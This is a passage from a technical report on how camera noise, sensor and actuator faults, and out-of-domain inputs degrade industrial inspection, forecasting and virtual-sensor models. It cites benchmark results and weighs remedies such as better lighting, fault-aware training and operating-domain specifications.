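An average gain of 3% is small, and it may have a drawback, because borderline pictures can include the faint defects that a plant most needs to find. The stability test also doesn't measure the effect of camera noise. Each picture has 90,000 pixels, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, random noise of about one and a half grey levels on every pixel has the same overall size as the average margin, but hardly any of it is in the direction of the decision boundary. AIST lists robustness to different camera brands and resolutions among the requirements for the example, and the test covers neither.

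Graded corruption tests come closer to what a camera does. They distort the test images at several strengths and measure the model's performance at each. The method goes back to ImageNet-C, which *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes as a collection of photographs with noise, blur, weather and digital distortions.

Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, ran such a test on a network that sorts photographs of steel into six kinds of surface defect. Blur, a brightness change and Gaussian noise each had a 70% chance of being applied to each of the 270 test pictures. The last column of the table, calculated from the camera noise equation, gives the number of electrons at which a white pixel would be equally noisy in a camera with a read noise of 10 electrons.

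| Blur radius (pixels) | Brightness change | Noise, share of full range | Correct-answer rate | Electrons in an equally noisy white pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 99.3% | – |
| 0.6 | up to 12% | 6% | 87.8% | about 360 |
| 1.2 | up to 24% | 12% | 38.5% | about 125 |
| 1.8 | up to 36% | 18% | 33.7% | about 73 |

Guessing would be right 17% of the time. Most of the drop in accuracy comes between the mild and middle strengths, so a team that had tested only the mild one would have had little warning. However, the noise level at which accuracy collapses corresponds to very dim images. A well-lit inspection station should collect thousands of electrons per pixel, though a drone under a pipe rack at dusk may not. The three disturbances were applied together, so the figures do not show which did the most harm. The dataset also contains no defect-free steel, so the figures cannot separate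 misses from false alarms.

*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* tests good parts as well as defective ones. It disturbed factory images with one or two changes each, drawn from blur or noise, altered lighting or shadows, and small shifts in camera position. It then compared eight anomaly detectors by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen defective part gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one (50% for guessing). The disturbances lowered every detector's AUROC by at least 17 points. The table shows four of the detectors and the share of good parts that each passes when its threshold is set to miss 2% of defective parts.

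| Detector | AUROC, clean | AUROC, disturbed | Good parts passed, clean | Good parts passed, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6% | 74.4% | 40.9% | 14.2% |
| MMR | 91.2% | 65.2% | 44.4% | 17.3% |
| CSFlow | 87.9% | 59.4% | 37.1% | 3.6% |
| RD4AD | 90.7% | 48.6% | 44.7% | 2.0% |

The last two columns matter most for a plant. With misses held at 2%, RD4AD raised false alarms on 55% of good parts before the disturbance and 98% after it, no better than flagging parts at random. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* suggests that PatchCore held up better because it ignores the earliest layer of its image network. Early layers respond to fine local detail, which noise and blur alter first. But the mix includes rotated and cropped pictures, so camera noise accounts for only part of these losses. *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2025)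 tested Gaussian noise separately at five strengths, and every detector it compared got worse as the noise grew.

A change in exposure can make inspection less reliable even without added grain. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, tested detectors that look for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts, such as two pushpins in one compartment of a box. They left some test pictures unchanged, darkened others by 20%, 40% or 60%, and shrank the scene in the rest by 5% to 15%. Every part was still visible, but AUROC fell from 97.7% to 68.1% for the detector CSAD and from 96.4% to 62.3% for another, SALAD.

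The two detectors failed in different ways. SALAD still ranked faulty products above good ones fairly well among pictures taken under the same conditions, but its scores rose with the disturbance, so a single threshold no longer worked across all conditions. CSAD had trouble separating good products from faulty ones even within a single condition. At the strongest disturbance settings, both detectors gave most good products a higher anomaly score than a typical faulty product in an undisturbed picture, which would cause many false alarms in a plant.

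Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Snap, Segment, Deploy*, studied a different task, finding and naming gearbox parts for a wearable assistant that guides assembly workers. They trained a small detector on 4,000 composite pictures and tested it on 196 real photographs and ten disturbed copies of each. In one example, simulated ISO noise, the grain that appears at high camera gain, made the detector miss every part it had found in the clean picture. In another, a disturbance too slight to see made it confuse similar parts. The detector was weak to begin with. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding and naming objects, was between 0.20 and 0.30, depending on the training and inference methods. These single examples show that noise can cause complete failure, but not how often it does.

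Models trained on large general-purpose datasets can still fail on noisy images. Gupta and Passerone show four widely used image networks, including ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, changing their answers on noisy and distorted photographs. These examples are also only illustrations, and the accuracy figures in their review are for deliberate attacks, which are weak evidence of how random noise affects accuracy.

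Vision-language models answer written questions about a picture. *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models small enough to run on factory equipment, with a few larger ones for comparison. It used 410 inspection images and repeated the questions with motion blur on half of the images and low light on the other half. The best small models did better than OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, but poor image quality was one of the conditions in which their answers stopped reflecting what the picture showed. The wording of the question also caused errors. One model reported exposed copper wires when asked a neutral question about a cable, but agreed that the same cable had no major defects when asked to confirm it. A team that uses such a model should list question wording as a noise candidate alongside blur and low light.

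### Remedies and what they cost on clean images

The table compares how much each remedy improves performance on disturbed images and reduces it on clean ones. The figures come from different models and datasets, so they give only a rough idea of the size of these effects.

| Remedy | Gain on disturbed pictures | Cost on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the disturbance with better light and a shorter exposure | At most 11 points of correct-answer rate at the mild strength and 61 at the middle one (from the steel test of Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya) | None, but the model may need new training pictures |
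| Denoise by averaging 3 by 3 pixels | Calculated: wide defects stand out three times as far, single-pixel pits a third as far | Blurs small defects |
| Set a separate threshold for each lighting and camera condition | At most about 23 points of AUROC for SALAD and 7 for CSAD (Efe and Temizel) | None |
| Add darkened and shrunken copies to the training set | 1.6 points of AUROC (Efe and Temizel) | None; a gain of 1.7 points |
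| Replace CSAD with a classifier trained on good and artificially faulty pictures | 24 points of AUROC (Efe and Temizel) | 4.5 points |

Better lighting comes first because it adds information that no later step can supply. Collecting the light in one exposure is also better than spreading it over many. Averaging 25 pictures of 400 electrons each uses as much light as one picture of 10,000, but the 5% scratch then stands out by 4.5 noise widths instead of 5, because every readout adds noise. The part must also stay still for all 25 pictures. In the steel test, the gain would reach the figures in the table only if the plant removed all the blur, brightness change and noise.

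Denoising reduces noise in an image after the camera has taken it. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours cuts random noise to a third. A defect several pixels wide keeps its contrast, so at 400 electrons that contrast rises from 0.9 noise widths to 2.7. A scratch one pixel wide fills three of the nine pixels and loses two thirds of its contrast, so it stays at 0.9. A one-pixel pit drops to 0.3. Filters that average only similar-looking patches blur less. Gupta and Passerone describe research in which such a filter, built into the network, worked best, but it was designed to resist deliberate attacks. Few measurements exist of how denoising affects inspection models under ordinary camera noise. A team that wants to use denoising should compare how many of its smallest defects the model misses with and without the filter.

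Using a separate threshold for each condition requires a way to tell which condition applies, such as a light meter beside the camera. It helps only if the detector still ranks pictures correctly within each condition, as SALAD does.

The evidence on training with disturbed copies is mixed. Efe and Temizel had already trained their classifier on blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. Adding darkened and shrunken copies improved its scores on both clean and disturbed pictures, but the added changes covered the same ranges as the test, which favours the method. *Noise & pattern* (2025) also found no drop in performance on clean pictures. Its network, trained with artificial corruption and Gaussian noise, reached an AUROC of 100% on undisturbed carpet, grid, leather, tile and wood. Several rival methods came close to 100% on these textures, though, so a small drop would have been hard to detect.

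In harder conditions, training on the noise may not be enough. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) trained detectors on pictures from all the camera and lighting set-ups in the test. The best reached an AUROC of only 81.3%, because the models had difficulty distinguishing subtle defects from normal parts that looked different under another light. Training on one disturbance can also make a model worse on others, as Ford and colleagues found with fog and contrast.

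A plant that already has disturbed pictures can adapt its detector to them. In *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, a detector adapted to 20% of the disturbed pictures reached an AUROC of 96.6% under blur and 96.4% under changed brightness, but 87.9% under Gaussian noise and 84.5% under changed contrast. Adapting to all the pictures raised the average across the four disturbances by only 1.5 points, so a fairly small sample works nearly as well. The lower scores for noise and contrast suggest that these are better dealt with at the camera.

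### When synthetic noise misrepresents a real camera

Most of these studies altered the images with software. The simplest method adds equal Gaussian noise to every pixel, but in a real camera the noise depends on brightness. With a read noise of 10 electrons, a bright pixel with 10,000 electrons varies by about 100 electrons, and a dark one with 400 varies by about 22. Adding noise of 100 electrons everywhere therefore gives the dark pixel more than four times its real noise. A team that relied on such a test might reject a model for failing in shadows that the real camera records quite well.

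Simulated darkness, by contrast, understates the effect of noise. Multiplying a picture by 0.4 shrinks the noise along with the signal, so a 5% scratch at 10,000 electrons still stands out by 5 noise widths. A real camera that receives 40% of the light collects 4,000 electrons, and the same scratch stands out by only 3.1 noise widths. Efe and Temizel acknowledge that real low light adds sensor noise and uneven illumination, which their darkening does not simulate. Their detectors could therefore perform worse on real dim pictures than they did in the test.

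The order of the steps also matters. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya added noise after resizing the pictures. In a real system, the noise is present before resizing, and shrinking a picture by averaging reduces it. If software averages each block of 4 by 4 pixels into one, independent noise falls to a quarter of its original strength, so adding noise at the camera's original strength after resizing would make it four times too strong.

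Gaussian noise that varies from pixel to pixel and from picture to picture does not reproduce stripes, defective pixels or dust. A model trained and tested with one camera may learn to disregard that camera's fixed pattern of such defects and then fail when the plant replaces the camera. The only reliable way to test for this is with pictures from a second camera.

A team can measure how much noise its own camera produces with what EMVA calls the photon transfer method. The team takes two pictures of an evenly lit grey surface at each of several brightness levels and subtracts one picture in each pair from the other. This cancels the fixed pattern, and half the variance of the difference is the random noise variance σ_y². A plot of this variance against brightness is a straight line whose slope is the gain K.

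Suppose the variance is 1.40 at 50 grey levels above the dark value and 5.15 at 200. The slope is 3.75/150 = 0.025 levels per electron, so each level represents 40 electrons. Extending the line to zero brightness gives a variance of 0.15. Subtracting 1/12 for rounding and dividing by the square of the slope gives about 107, and the square root of that is a read noise of roughly 10 electrons. With the slope and the read noise, the team can add the right amount of noise for any brightness and simulate a dimmer lamp.

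The method works only on raw data from a camera with a linear response. Colour cameras usually fill in missing colour values from neighbouring pixels, and many cameras also denoise or sharpen the picture. These steps make the errors of neighbouring pixels depend on each other, and EMVA excludes such cases from its linear model. Jähne's *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras* notes that the simple model no longer suffices for a growing number of cameras, and EMVA has published a separate general version of the standard for them. If a camera's processing cannot be switched off, it is usually easier to dim the lamp, speed up the belt or put the lens slightly out of focus, and test the model on the resulting pictures.

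## Sensor and actuator errors in signal data

Temperature, pressure, flow, vibration and gas sensors send a model a series of numbers instead of a picture. An engineer can usually see blur in a photograph, but a thermometer that reads three degrees too high produces a curve that looks normal.

### The types of sensor error

Four kinds of error affect almost every reading to some degree, and they fit into one formula:

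*y*(*t*) = *g* × *x*(*t*) + *b* + *c* × *t* + *e*(*t*).

Here *x*(*t*) is the true value at time *t* and *y*(*t*) is the reading. The gain *g* is 1 in a perfect sensor, *b* is a constant offset, *c* is the drift per unit of time, and *e*(*t*) is random noise. Suppose the true temperature is 60 °C, the gain is 1.02, the offset is 0.5 °C, and the sensor has drifted upwards by 0.1 °C a month for six months. It reads 61.2 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 62.3 °C, plus noise. Real drift is seldom linear for long, but a linear approximation is often close enough over a few weeks.

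The other five errors do not fit the formula. A stuck sensor repeats one value, a spike is a single reading far from the true value, and a dropout leaves a gap. A saturated sensor gives its maximum or minimum reading whenever the true value is outside its range. A timing error assigns a correct reading to the wrong time. The table shows each type of error in eight readings from a tank, taken one minute apart.

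| Error | Readings in °C |
|---|---|
| None (true values) | 50, 52, 54, 56, 58, 60, 58, 56 |
| Random noise | 50.7, 51.4, 54.2, 57.1, 57.5, 60.3, 58.8, 55.2 |
| Offset of +3 | 53, 55, 57, 59, 61, 63, 61, 59 |
| Gain of 1.1 | 55.0, 57.2, 59.4, 61.6, 63.8, 66.0, 63.8, 61.6 |
| Drift of +0.5 a minute | 50, 52.5, 55, 57.5, 60, 62.5, 61, 59.5 |
| Stuck from the third reading | 50, 52, 54, 54, 54, 54, 54, 54 |
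| Spike | 50, 52, 54, 95, 58, 60, 58, 56 |
| Dropout | 50, 52, 54, –, –, –, 58, 56 |
| Saturation at 57 | 50, 52, 54, 56, 57, 57, 57, 56 |
| Timing error of one minute | 48, 50, 52, 54, 56, 58, 60, 58 |

Only the spike and the dropout are obvious at a glance, and many live systems hide the dropout by filling the gap with the last valid reading. The model then receives 54, 54, 54, 54 and 58, as it would if the sensor had been stuck for three minutes.

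How much an error matters depends on what the model calculates. If the model uses only the change from one reading to the next, an offset disappears, but independent random noise gets about 1.4 times larger. A timing error does little harm while the signal is steady. But if the model compares this tank with another whose thermometer is on time, the delay makes this tank appear 2 °C too cold during the rise and 2 °C too warm during the fall.

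Each kind of sensor has its typical faults. Thermocouples drift because heat slowly alters their metals. Dirt can block the thin tube that leads to a pressure sensor and leave the reading stuck. Deposits in a flow meter change its gain, and the gain of a gas sensor falls with age. A loose mounting makes a vibration sensor distort fast vibrations, and a violent shock saturates the sensor.

The errors can be large. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg et al., 2026) cites aerospace work with offsets between 1.2% and 60% of the nominal value and gains between 0.3 and 0.7. It also describes a measuring buoy on which a low battery disturbed every temperature sensor at once. A list of possible noise sources should therefore include shared causes, such as power supplies, clocks and network switches, as well as individual sensors.

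### Actuators that miss their commanded position

A model that relies on commands can misjudge the state of the process when an actuator doesn't fully carry them out, as with the worn valve that stops at 46% instead of 50%. Suppose a model estimates the heat that a reaction gives off by multiplying the flow of cooling water by the water's rise in temperature. The line has no flow meter, so the model calculates the flow from the valve command. If flow is proportional to the valve opening, the calculated flow is 50/46 = 1.087 times the real flow, and the model overestimates the heat by 8.7%. A reaction giving off a normal amount of heat would then trigger an alarm set at 5% above normal.

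When the same valve closes from 80% to 50%, friction may stop it at 54%, so the flow value used in the model is too low. If the heat rises by 8%, the estimate is 1.08 × 50/54 = 1.00 times the normal value, and the rise does not show. Subtracting a constant does not fix the error, because its direction depends on the valve's last movement. A position sensor on the valve or a flow meter in the line would fix it.

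Positioning errors also change what a sensor or camera measures. If a robot arm holds a camera half a metre from a weld and the wrist is 0.2 degrees off, the view shifts by 1.7 millimetres, or 17 pixels at 0.1 millimetres per pixel. Software that crops a 30-pixel-wide strip around the weld's expected position would then miss the weld's centre. An ultrasonic gauge on the same arm would measure thickness accurately, but in the wrong place.

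A team can measure such errors before training a model by logging commanded and actual positions over a few hundred movements in both directions.

### Early measurements with random noise

Two earlier studies added artificial random noise to real industrial or laboratory recordings. In *Influence of measurement uncertainty on machine learning results* (2023), Dorst, Schneider and colleagues used a metal-oxide gas sensor that cycles through a range of temperatures, because its response to each gas changes with temperature. They exposed it to 500 gas mixtures, left out the data from the first three because the sensor was still settling, and trained a linear regression model to estimate the formaldehyde concentration from the shape of each two-minute cycle.

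The output is a concentration, so error is measured as the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. The RMSE was 15.3 parts per billion (ppb) on undisturbed test data. Noise levels are given as signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, where 20 decibels less means ten times as much noise. The RMSE was about 19 ppb at 70 decibels, 60 ppb at 50 and about 80 ppb at 45. The limit for formaldehyde is 81 ppb, so at 45 decibels the sensor was useless for checking it. The errors at these three noise levels include a noise contribution that Dorst and colleagues calculated by uncertainty propagation. Tests on actual noisy data gave slightly lower values.

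At a signal-to-noise ratio of 50 decibels, the noise is only about 0.3% of the whole signal, but a large part of that signal hardly changes between gases. The model depends on much smaller differences, which noise of this size can hide.

A larger version of the model was more accurate than the smaller one on clean data, with an error of 13.3 ppb, but less accurate when the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 80 decibels. At 50 decibels, its error was about 80 ppb, compared with 60 ppb for the smaller model.

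The milling study, *Assessing the Influence of Sensor-Induced Noise on Machine-Learning-Based Changeover Detection*, classified 21,940 records from a five-axis machine as changeover or production. Eight of the ten input variables came from the machine's controller, and the other two from a system that tracked the worker's position on the shop floor. The study added noise to five variables: the feed rate, its manual override, the spindle speed and the worker's two coordinates. The model was LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

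The output here is a class, so performance is measured by the correct-answer rate. With Gaussian noise, this rate stayed near 98% up to an intensity of 20% and then fell steadily. At an intensity of 80%, the rate was 77.5% for coloured noise (in which neighbouring errors resemble each other), 85% for 1/f noise (which is strongest at low frequencies) and 98.9% for uniform noise (which is equally likely to take any value within fixed limits). In a separate comparison, the false-positive rate was between 1.1% and 2.4% with Gaussian noise and at most 0.3% with Brown noise (which drifts slowly and randomly).

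The study classes Brown noise as safe, though the correct-answer rate still dropped by up to 10% at scattered intensities. A more general problem is that both the training and the test data contained the noise, whereas a sensor may deteriorate only after the model is in service. In the gas experiment, training on equally noisy data cut the error at 50 decibels from 60.2 to 34.3 ppb, so the milling figures probably understate the harm from noise that appears after training.

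### Forecasting with faulty sensors

Random noise is one of the nine types, and SensorFault-Bench, a benchmark that Windmann and colleagues published in May 2026, covers most of the others. It tests forecasting, in which a model predicts future values from recent ones. Its four datasets contain hourly readings from an air-quality station in Beijing, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and 862 road sensors around San Francisco. Each model receives the previous 96 hours of readings. For the first two datasets, it predicts one quantity (fine dust or turbine power) over the next 6 hours, and for the other two it predicts every channel over the next 96 hours.

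The benchmark injects eight faults into the input and leaves the values to be predicted untouched. Each fault has a severity between zero and a maximum, and the results are averages over that range. The sizes are in standard deviations of each channel:

- an offset of up to 0.75 (which the benchmark calls drift), a gain of down to 0.25, random noise of up to 1, or a single spike of up to 7.5;
- a signal that half the window shows stretched up to five times or compressed up to ten times, as if the clock ran at the wrong speed;
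- a channel stuck for up to the whole window, or a gap of up to half the window in all channels, filled with the last valid reading.

Except for the gap, each fault affects at most half of the channels.

The simplest of the seven forecasters repeats the last value or the last day. DLinear is a linear model, and GRU, ModernTCN, TSMixer and PatchTST are neural networks of different designs. Chronos-2 is a large pretrained forecaster, used without training on these datasets. The table gives each model's mean squared error (MSE) on clean data, with the channels scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The number in brackets is the factor by which that error grew under the fault that affected the model most.

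| Model | Air quality | Wind turbine | Transformer | Road traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat last value or day | 0.353 (1.35) | 0.389 (1.32) | 0.634 (1.29) | 1.270 (1.21) |
| DLinear | 0.329 (1.63) | 0.340 (1.26) | 0.438 (1.25) | 0.684 (1.18) |
| GRU | 0.281 (1.25) | 0.346 (1.06) | 0.664 (1.06) | 0.726 (1.28) |
| ModernTCN | 0.301 (1.50) | 0.336 (1.18) | 0.462 (1.22) | 0.575 (1.27) |
| TSMixer | 0.359 (1.15) | 0.353 (1.26) | 0.475 (1.17) | 0.631 (1.29) |
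| PatchTST | 0.338 (1.38) | 0.354 (1.20) | 0.431 (1.31) | 0.453 (1.68) |
| Chronos-2 | 0.349 (1.23) | 0.401 (1.16) | 0.496 (1.45) | 0.602 (1.91) |

Chronos-2 lost the most accuracy on the transformer and traffic data. A stuck sensor increased its error more than any other fault on both datasets, from 0.602 to 1.150 on the traffic data. Windmann and colleagues suggest that a model not trained on the task has difficulty telling a stuck sensor from a steady process, though their results do not isolate the cause.

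The model with the lowest error on clean data was not always the best one under faults. On the traffic data, PatchTST clearly had the lowest clean error, but its worst fault raised its error to 0.759, while ModernTCN's rose only to 0.728. The factor by which faults raise a model's error can also be misleading. Faults barely raised GRU's error on the transformer data, but its clean error was so high that DLinear was still more accurate under its own worst fault (0.548 against 0.707).

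Noise was usually the worst fault for air quality and the turbine, and stuck or missing readings were usually the worst for the transformer and traffic. A further experiment suggests that the number of quantities predicted is one reason for this difference. When the models predicted only the transformer's oil temperature, errors in the values (mostly noise or a low gain) became the worst fault for all seven over 96 hours. Over 6 hours, the error on clean data was only about 0.02, so even a modest disturbance was large by comparison, and the worst fault multiplied the error by 5.6 to 7.5. Process plants often make short-range predictions of a single slow quantity, so these factors are more relevant to them than the milder ones in the table.

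Chance in training also affected robustness to sensor faults. Windmann and colleagues trained PatchTST on the air-quality data three times with different random seeds, each time choosing the best settings on clean data. The clean errors were nearly equal, between 0.330 and 0.338, but the worst fault multiplied them by 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. The model with the 3.46-fold increase was highly sensitive to a single spike. Four of 14 settings with almost the same clean validation error were fragile in this way, so the clean error could not be used to identify them.

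### Estimating a quantity that no sensor measures

A virtual sensor estimates a quantity that is hard or expensive to measure from others that are easy to measure, such as a concentration in a reactor from temperatures, pressures and flows. The second benchmark, from September 2026, tests these models. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, used nine datasets:

- two on air pollution in Beijing;
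- one each on the charge of a battery, heart rate from a wrist device, one concentration in a simulated chemical plant, and tyre temperature;
- three on the sideways speed of racing cars.

The researchers compared two models built from decision trees, XGBoost and CatBoost, with four neural networks: ModernTCN, PatchTSMixer, xLSTM-Mixer and a transformer called TST. They injected ten types of fault, each at 20 severities, into one channel at a time. Offsets and noise went up to 3 standard deviations.

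Averaged over all faults, channels and severities, RMSE was 1.28 times its value on clean data for XGBoost, 1.39 times for CatBoost, 1.40 for PatchTSMixer, 1.53 for xLSTM-Mixer, 1.72 for TST and 2.11 for ModernTCN. The factors for forecasting are based on squared errors, so they are not directly comparable with these. Chronos-2's factor of 1.91 on traffic, for example, corresponds to 1.38 in RMSE.

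ModernTCN was the most accurate model on clean data and lost the most accuracy under faults. For tyre temperature, its error rose from 2.4 degrees to an average of 11.4, while XGBoost's rose from 3.7 to 4.4. For heart rate, ModernTCN's error rose from 2.4 to 5.3 beats per minute but was still far lower than XGBoost's, which rose from 9.5 to 12.4. Because the better model under faults differed between the two tasks, a plant has to compare models on its own data.

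The next table shows the factors by fault. The average covers the six models and three specially trained versions of TST.

| Fault | Average | XGBoost | ModernTCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck at a constant value | 1.92 | 1.63 | 3.24 |
| Offset | 1.81 | 1.55 | 2.98 |
| Linear drift within the window | 1.55 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| Random noise | 1.55 | 1.26 | 2.34 |
| Constant wrong gain | 1.46 | 1.22 | 2.32 |
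| Accelerating drift | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.86 |
| Gain that grows within the window | 1.29 | 1.14 | 1.73 |
| Spikes | 1.19 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| Hard saturation | 1.13 | 1.09 | 1.33 |
| Soft saturation | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.18 |

Persistent errors did the most damage. An offset affects every reading in the window, not just a few as a spike does, so the model has no undisturbed readings from that sensor. The benchmark does not model actuators separately, but a valve that stops short of its commanded position looks like an offset in the command channel, so that fault belongs near the top of this table.

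Saturation appears harmless partly because of how the benchmark defines it. At half severity, the limit is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, which leaves about 87% of normally distributed readings unchanged. In a plant, the readings beyond the limit may be the ones that indicate a failure, but an average over all readings gives them little weight.

Results varied even more between datasets than between faults. On the battery data, every model's error at least doubled, and ModernTCN's rose ninefold. In the simulated chemical plant, most models' error rose by less than 1%. This small increase is weak evidence of robustness. XGBoost's error on clean plant data was already 76% of the error from always predicting the average concentration, so it had little accuracy to lose. On the battery data, that figure was about 11%. The simulated plant also supplied 33 channels, only one of which was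 ever faulty.

Averaged results can hide the effect of a single faulty sensor. In almost every combination of model and dataset, at least one fault on one channel made the model no better than always predicting the average. On the tyre data, four of the six models performed this badly even at the lowest severity. But the stuck-value fault replaces the entire channel with a constant even at that severity, so the result may mean that the models depended heavily on one sensor, and it is weak evidence about small errors.

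Both benchmarks create their faults in software, and neither estimates how often each fault occurs in practice. They can help a team decide which faults to test first, but the team has to measure the size of the loss using its own model and recorded faults.

### Remedies and their measured gains

Brandt and colleagues trained the transformer TST in three ways. Adversarial training shifts some training inputs slightly in the direction that raises the error most. Channel dropout sets randomly chosen channels to their average, so that the model learns to work without them. Fault pretraining first teaches the model to reconstruct channels that contain simulated faults. The table, calculated from the paper's average results, compares each method with ordinary TST. The last column is for the case where another mechanism has identified the faulty channel and replaced it with its average from the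 training data.

| Change from ordinary TST | Error on clean data | Error under undetected faults | Error with the faulty channel replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | +33% | −3% | −2% |
| Channel dropout | +27% | +10% | −24% |
| Fault pretraining | +20% | −11% | −15% |
| CatBoost instead of TST | −2% | −21% | −15% |

Adversarial training lowered the ratio of faulty to clean error from 1.72 to 1.25, but mostly by raising the clean error. Channel dropout is worth using only with a reliable fault detector. With one, losing a channel raised the model's error by 3% on average, compared with 72% for ordinary TST. Without one, channel dropout made results worse, because it had trained the model to handle missing channels, not incorrect ones. Switching to decision trees did not increase error on average, so it is worth trying before any special training.

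In the forecasting benchmark, too, no remedy worked everywhere. On the air-quality data, adversarial training lowered the average worst-fault factor of five models from 1.38 to 1.25, and training with random noise did about as well. On the traffic data, where stuck and missing readings were the main problem, adversarial training raised the factor slightly. Training on simulated faults of other kinds lowered the traffic factor in all three repetitions, but only by 0.01 to 0.04. Averaging the forecasts of several models reduced the clean error on all four datasets and the worst-fault error by 0.007 to 0.037.

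Reversible instance normalisation, a popular technique, rescales each channel by its own average and spread within the current window. It lowered the clean error on the transformer and traffic data, but raised the worst-fault factor on all four datasets, including by 0.27 on traffic. A likely reason is that a stuck or shifted sensor distorts the average and spread, which then distort the whole channel.

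None of these four studies tested redundant sensors, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a tank is at 60 °C and has three thermometers, one of which is stuck at 54 °C. The mean of the readings is 58 °C, but the median, or middle value, is still 60 °C. If all three work and have independent noise of 1 °C, the mean reduces the noise to 0.58 °C and the median reduces it to 0.67 °C. The median is therefore slightly less precise, but it protects against one bad sensor. It doesn't protect against two sensors failing the same way, which could happen if they share a power supply.

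The milling study recommends smoothing filters against Gaussian noise but does not measure their effect on the model. Taking the median of three successive readings removes an isolated spike. Averaging the last five readings cuts independent noise to 45% of its original level, but it also delays the signal by two readings. If a tank warms by 2 °C a minute and is read once a minute, the average stays 4 °C too low, which could delay a warning. Neither filter removes an offset, a slow drift or a stuck value, which were among the more damaging faults for virtual sensors.

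## Inputs from outside the expected operating environment

Better sensors and filters do not help a model when every reading is correct but the plant is in a state nobody planned for. Engineers need a written description of the expected operating environment that is precise enough to check whether an input falls within it.

### How to write down an operating environment

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, builds the description from attributes and statements. An attribute is a property of the surroundings with a set of possible values, and a statement limits those values. An automated car that may drive only on motorways, only where there are no pedestrians and only below 60 km/h needs three attributes (a list of road types, a yes-or-no value and a number) and three statements. In symbols,

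environment = { *x* in *D*₁ × *D*₂ × … × *D*ₙ : *S*₁(*x*), …, *S*ₘ(*x*) are all true },

where *x* is one complete set of conditions, *D*ᵢ is the set of possible values of attribute *i*, and each *S* is a statement.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the attributes for aircraft into three groups. Environmental attributes describe the surroundings, operational attributes describe what the machine is doing, and system-health attributes specify whether the system has to work with worn or failed parts. The table applies these groups to a hypothetical drone that photographs pipes.

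| Group | Attribute | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Light on the pipe | 1,000 to 50,000 lux |
| Environmental | Weather | Dry or rain |
| Operational | Distance from the pipe | 2 to 5 metres |
| Operational | Pipe material | Carbon steel |
| System health | Lens | Cleaned within the last ten flights |
| Combination | Distance in rain | At most 3 metres |

The last row excludes some combinations of values that are each within their allowed range. For example, a picture taken from 5 metres in the rain meets every individual limit but is still outside the expected operating environment. Such combinations are harder to specify than the ranges. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) note in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that the range of a parameter can be quite evident, while the relations between parameters can be almost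 impossible to define beforehand, for example when they depend on the weather.

Kaakai and colleagues use a model for aircraft take-off as an example. Its specified operating environment covers speeds up to Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that at take-off, so either the product is not meant for them or a requirement is missing. The environment also extends to 1,300 feet below sea level. Because there are too few take-off data from below sea level, they restrict the model to sea level and above, while the software around it keeps the wider range. A plant could similarly commit to inspecting all its pipes, use the model only for the kinds it has enough pictures of, and have people inspect the rest.

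They also suggest recording how often the values occur, where relevant. A plant needs these frequencies to estimate the share of unexpected inputs, which limits how much those inputs can lower the overall rate of correct answers.

### Outside the environment or outside the data

A team decides what the operating environment covers, but the training data depend on what somebody happened to photograph, so the two overlap only partly. The next table gives an example of each case for the same drone.

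| | Resembles the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the environment** | A dry carbon-steel pipe at midday | A wet pipe, if all the training flights took place on dry days |
| **Outside the environment** | A stainless-steel pipe with the same grey paint as the carbon-steel ones | A pipe under snow |

The stainless pipe is the hardest of the four to catch. Stainless steel can crack without rusting, so a smooth grey surface is weaker evidence of a sound pipe than it is on carbon steel. The model will probably label the pipe "sound" with a high score, and no comparison with the training pictures will reveal a problem. The plant's pipe register would reveal it, because it lists the material. By contrast, software that looks for unfamiliar pictures may well reject the wet pipe, although the team promised to handle rain. The remedy is to fly on wet days and collect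 the missing pictures.

An input's cell also depends on which attributes the team thought of. Without the row for pipe material, the stainless pipe would count as inside. Kaakai and colleagues call such an input a novelty, meaning that it lies inside the environment as written but would lie outside it if the description had one more parameter. They use "inlier" for bad data that a handling error puts in the middle of the environment. If a thermometer reports 60 °F and the software treats it as 60 °C, a cold bearing at 16 °C looks like one in normal operation.

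### How inputs leave the environment

When operating conditions change, the inputs (*x*) may look different, which is a change in P(*x*). The distribution of right answers (*y*) may also change, because one class becomes more common or a new one appears, which is a change in P(*y*). The same picture or reading may also have a different right answer than before, which is a change in P(*y* | *x*).

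| Event | Inputs | Classes | Meaning of the same input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season and sunlight | Low sun adds glare and long shadows | Wet months may bring more corrosion | Unchanged |
| New product or supplier | New shapes, colours or alloys | The share of defects may change | A groove that used to be a defect may now be part of the design |
| Start-up and shutdown | Temperatures and loads pass through unusual values | Faults caused by rapid heating become more common | 40 °C in a reactor is normal during heating but a fault in production |
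| Maintenance | A new bearing vibrates less | Worn bearings become rarer | A level that was normal for the old bearing may mean damage in the new one |
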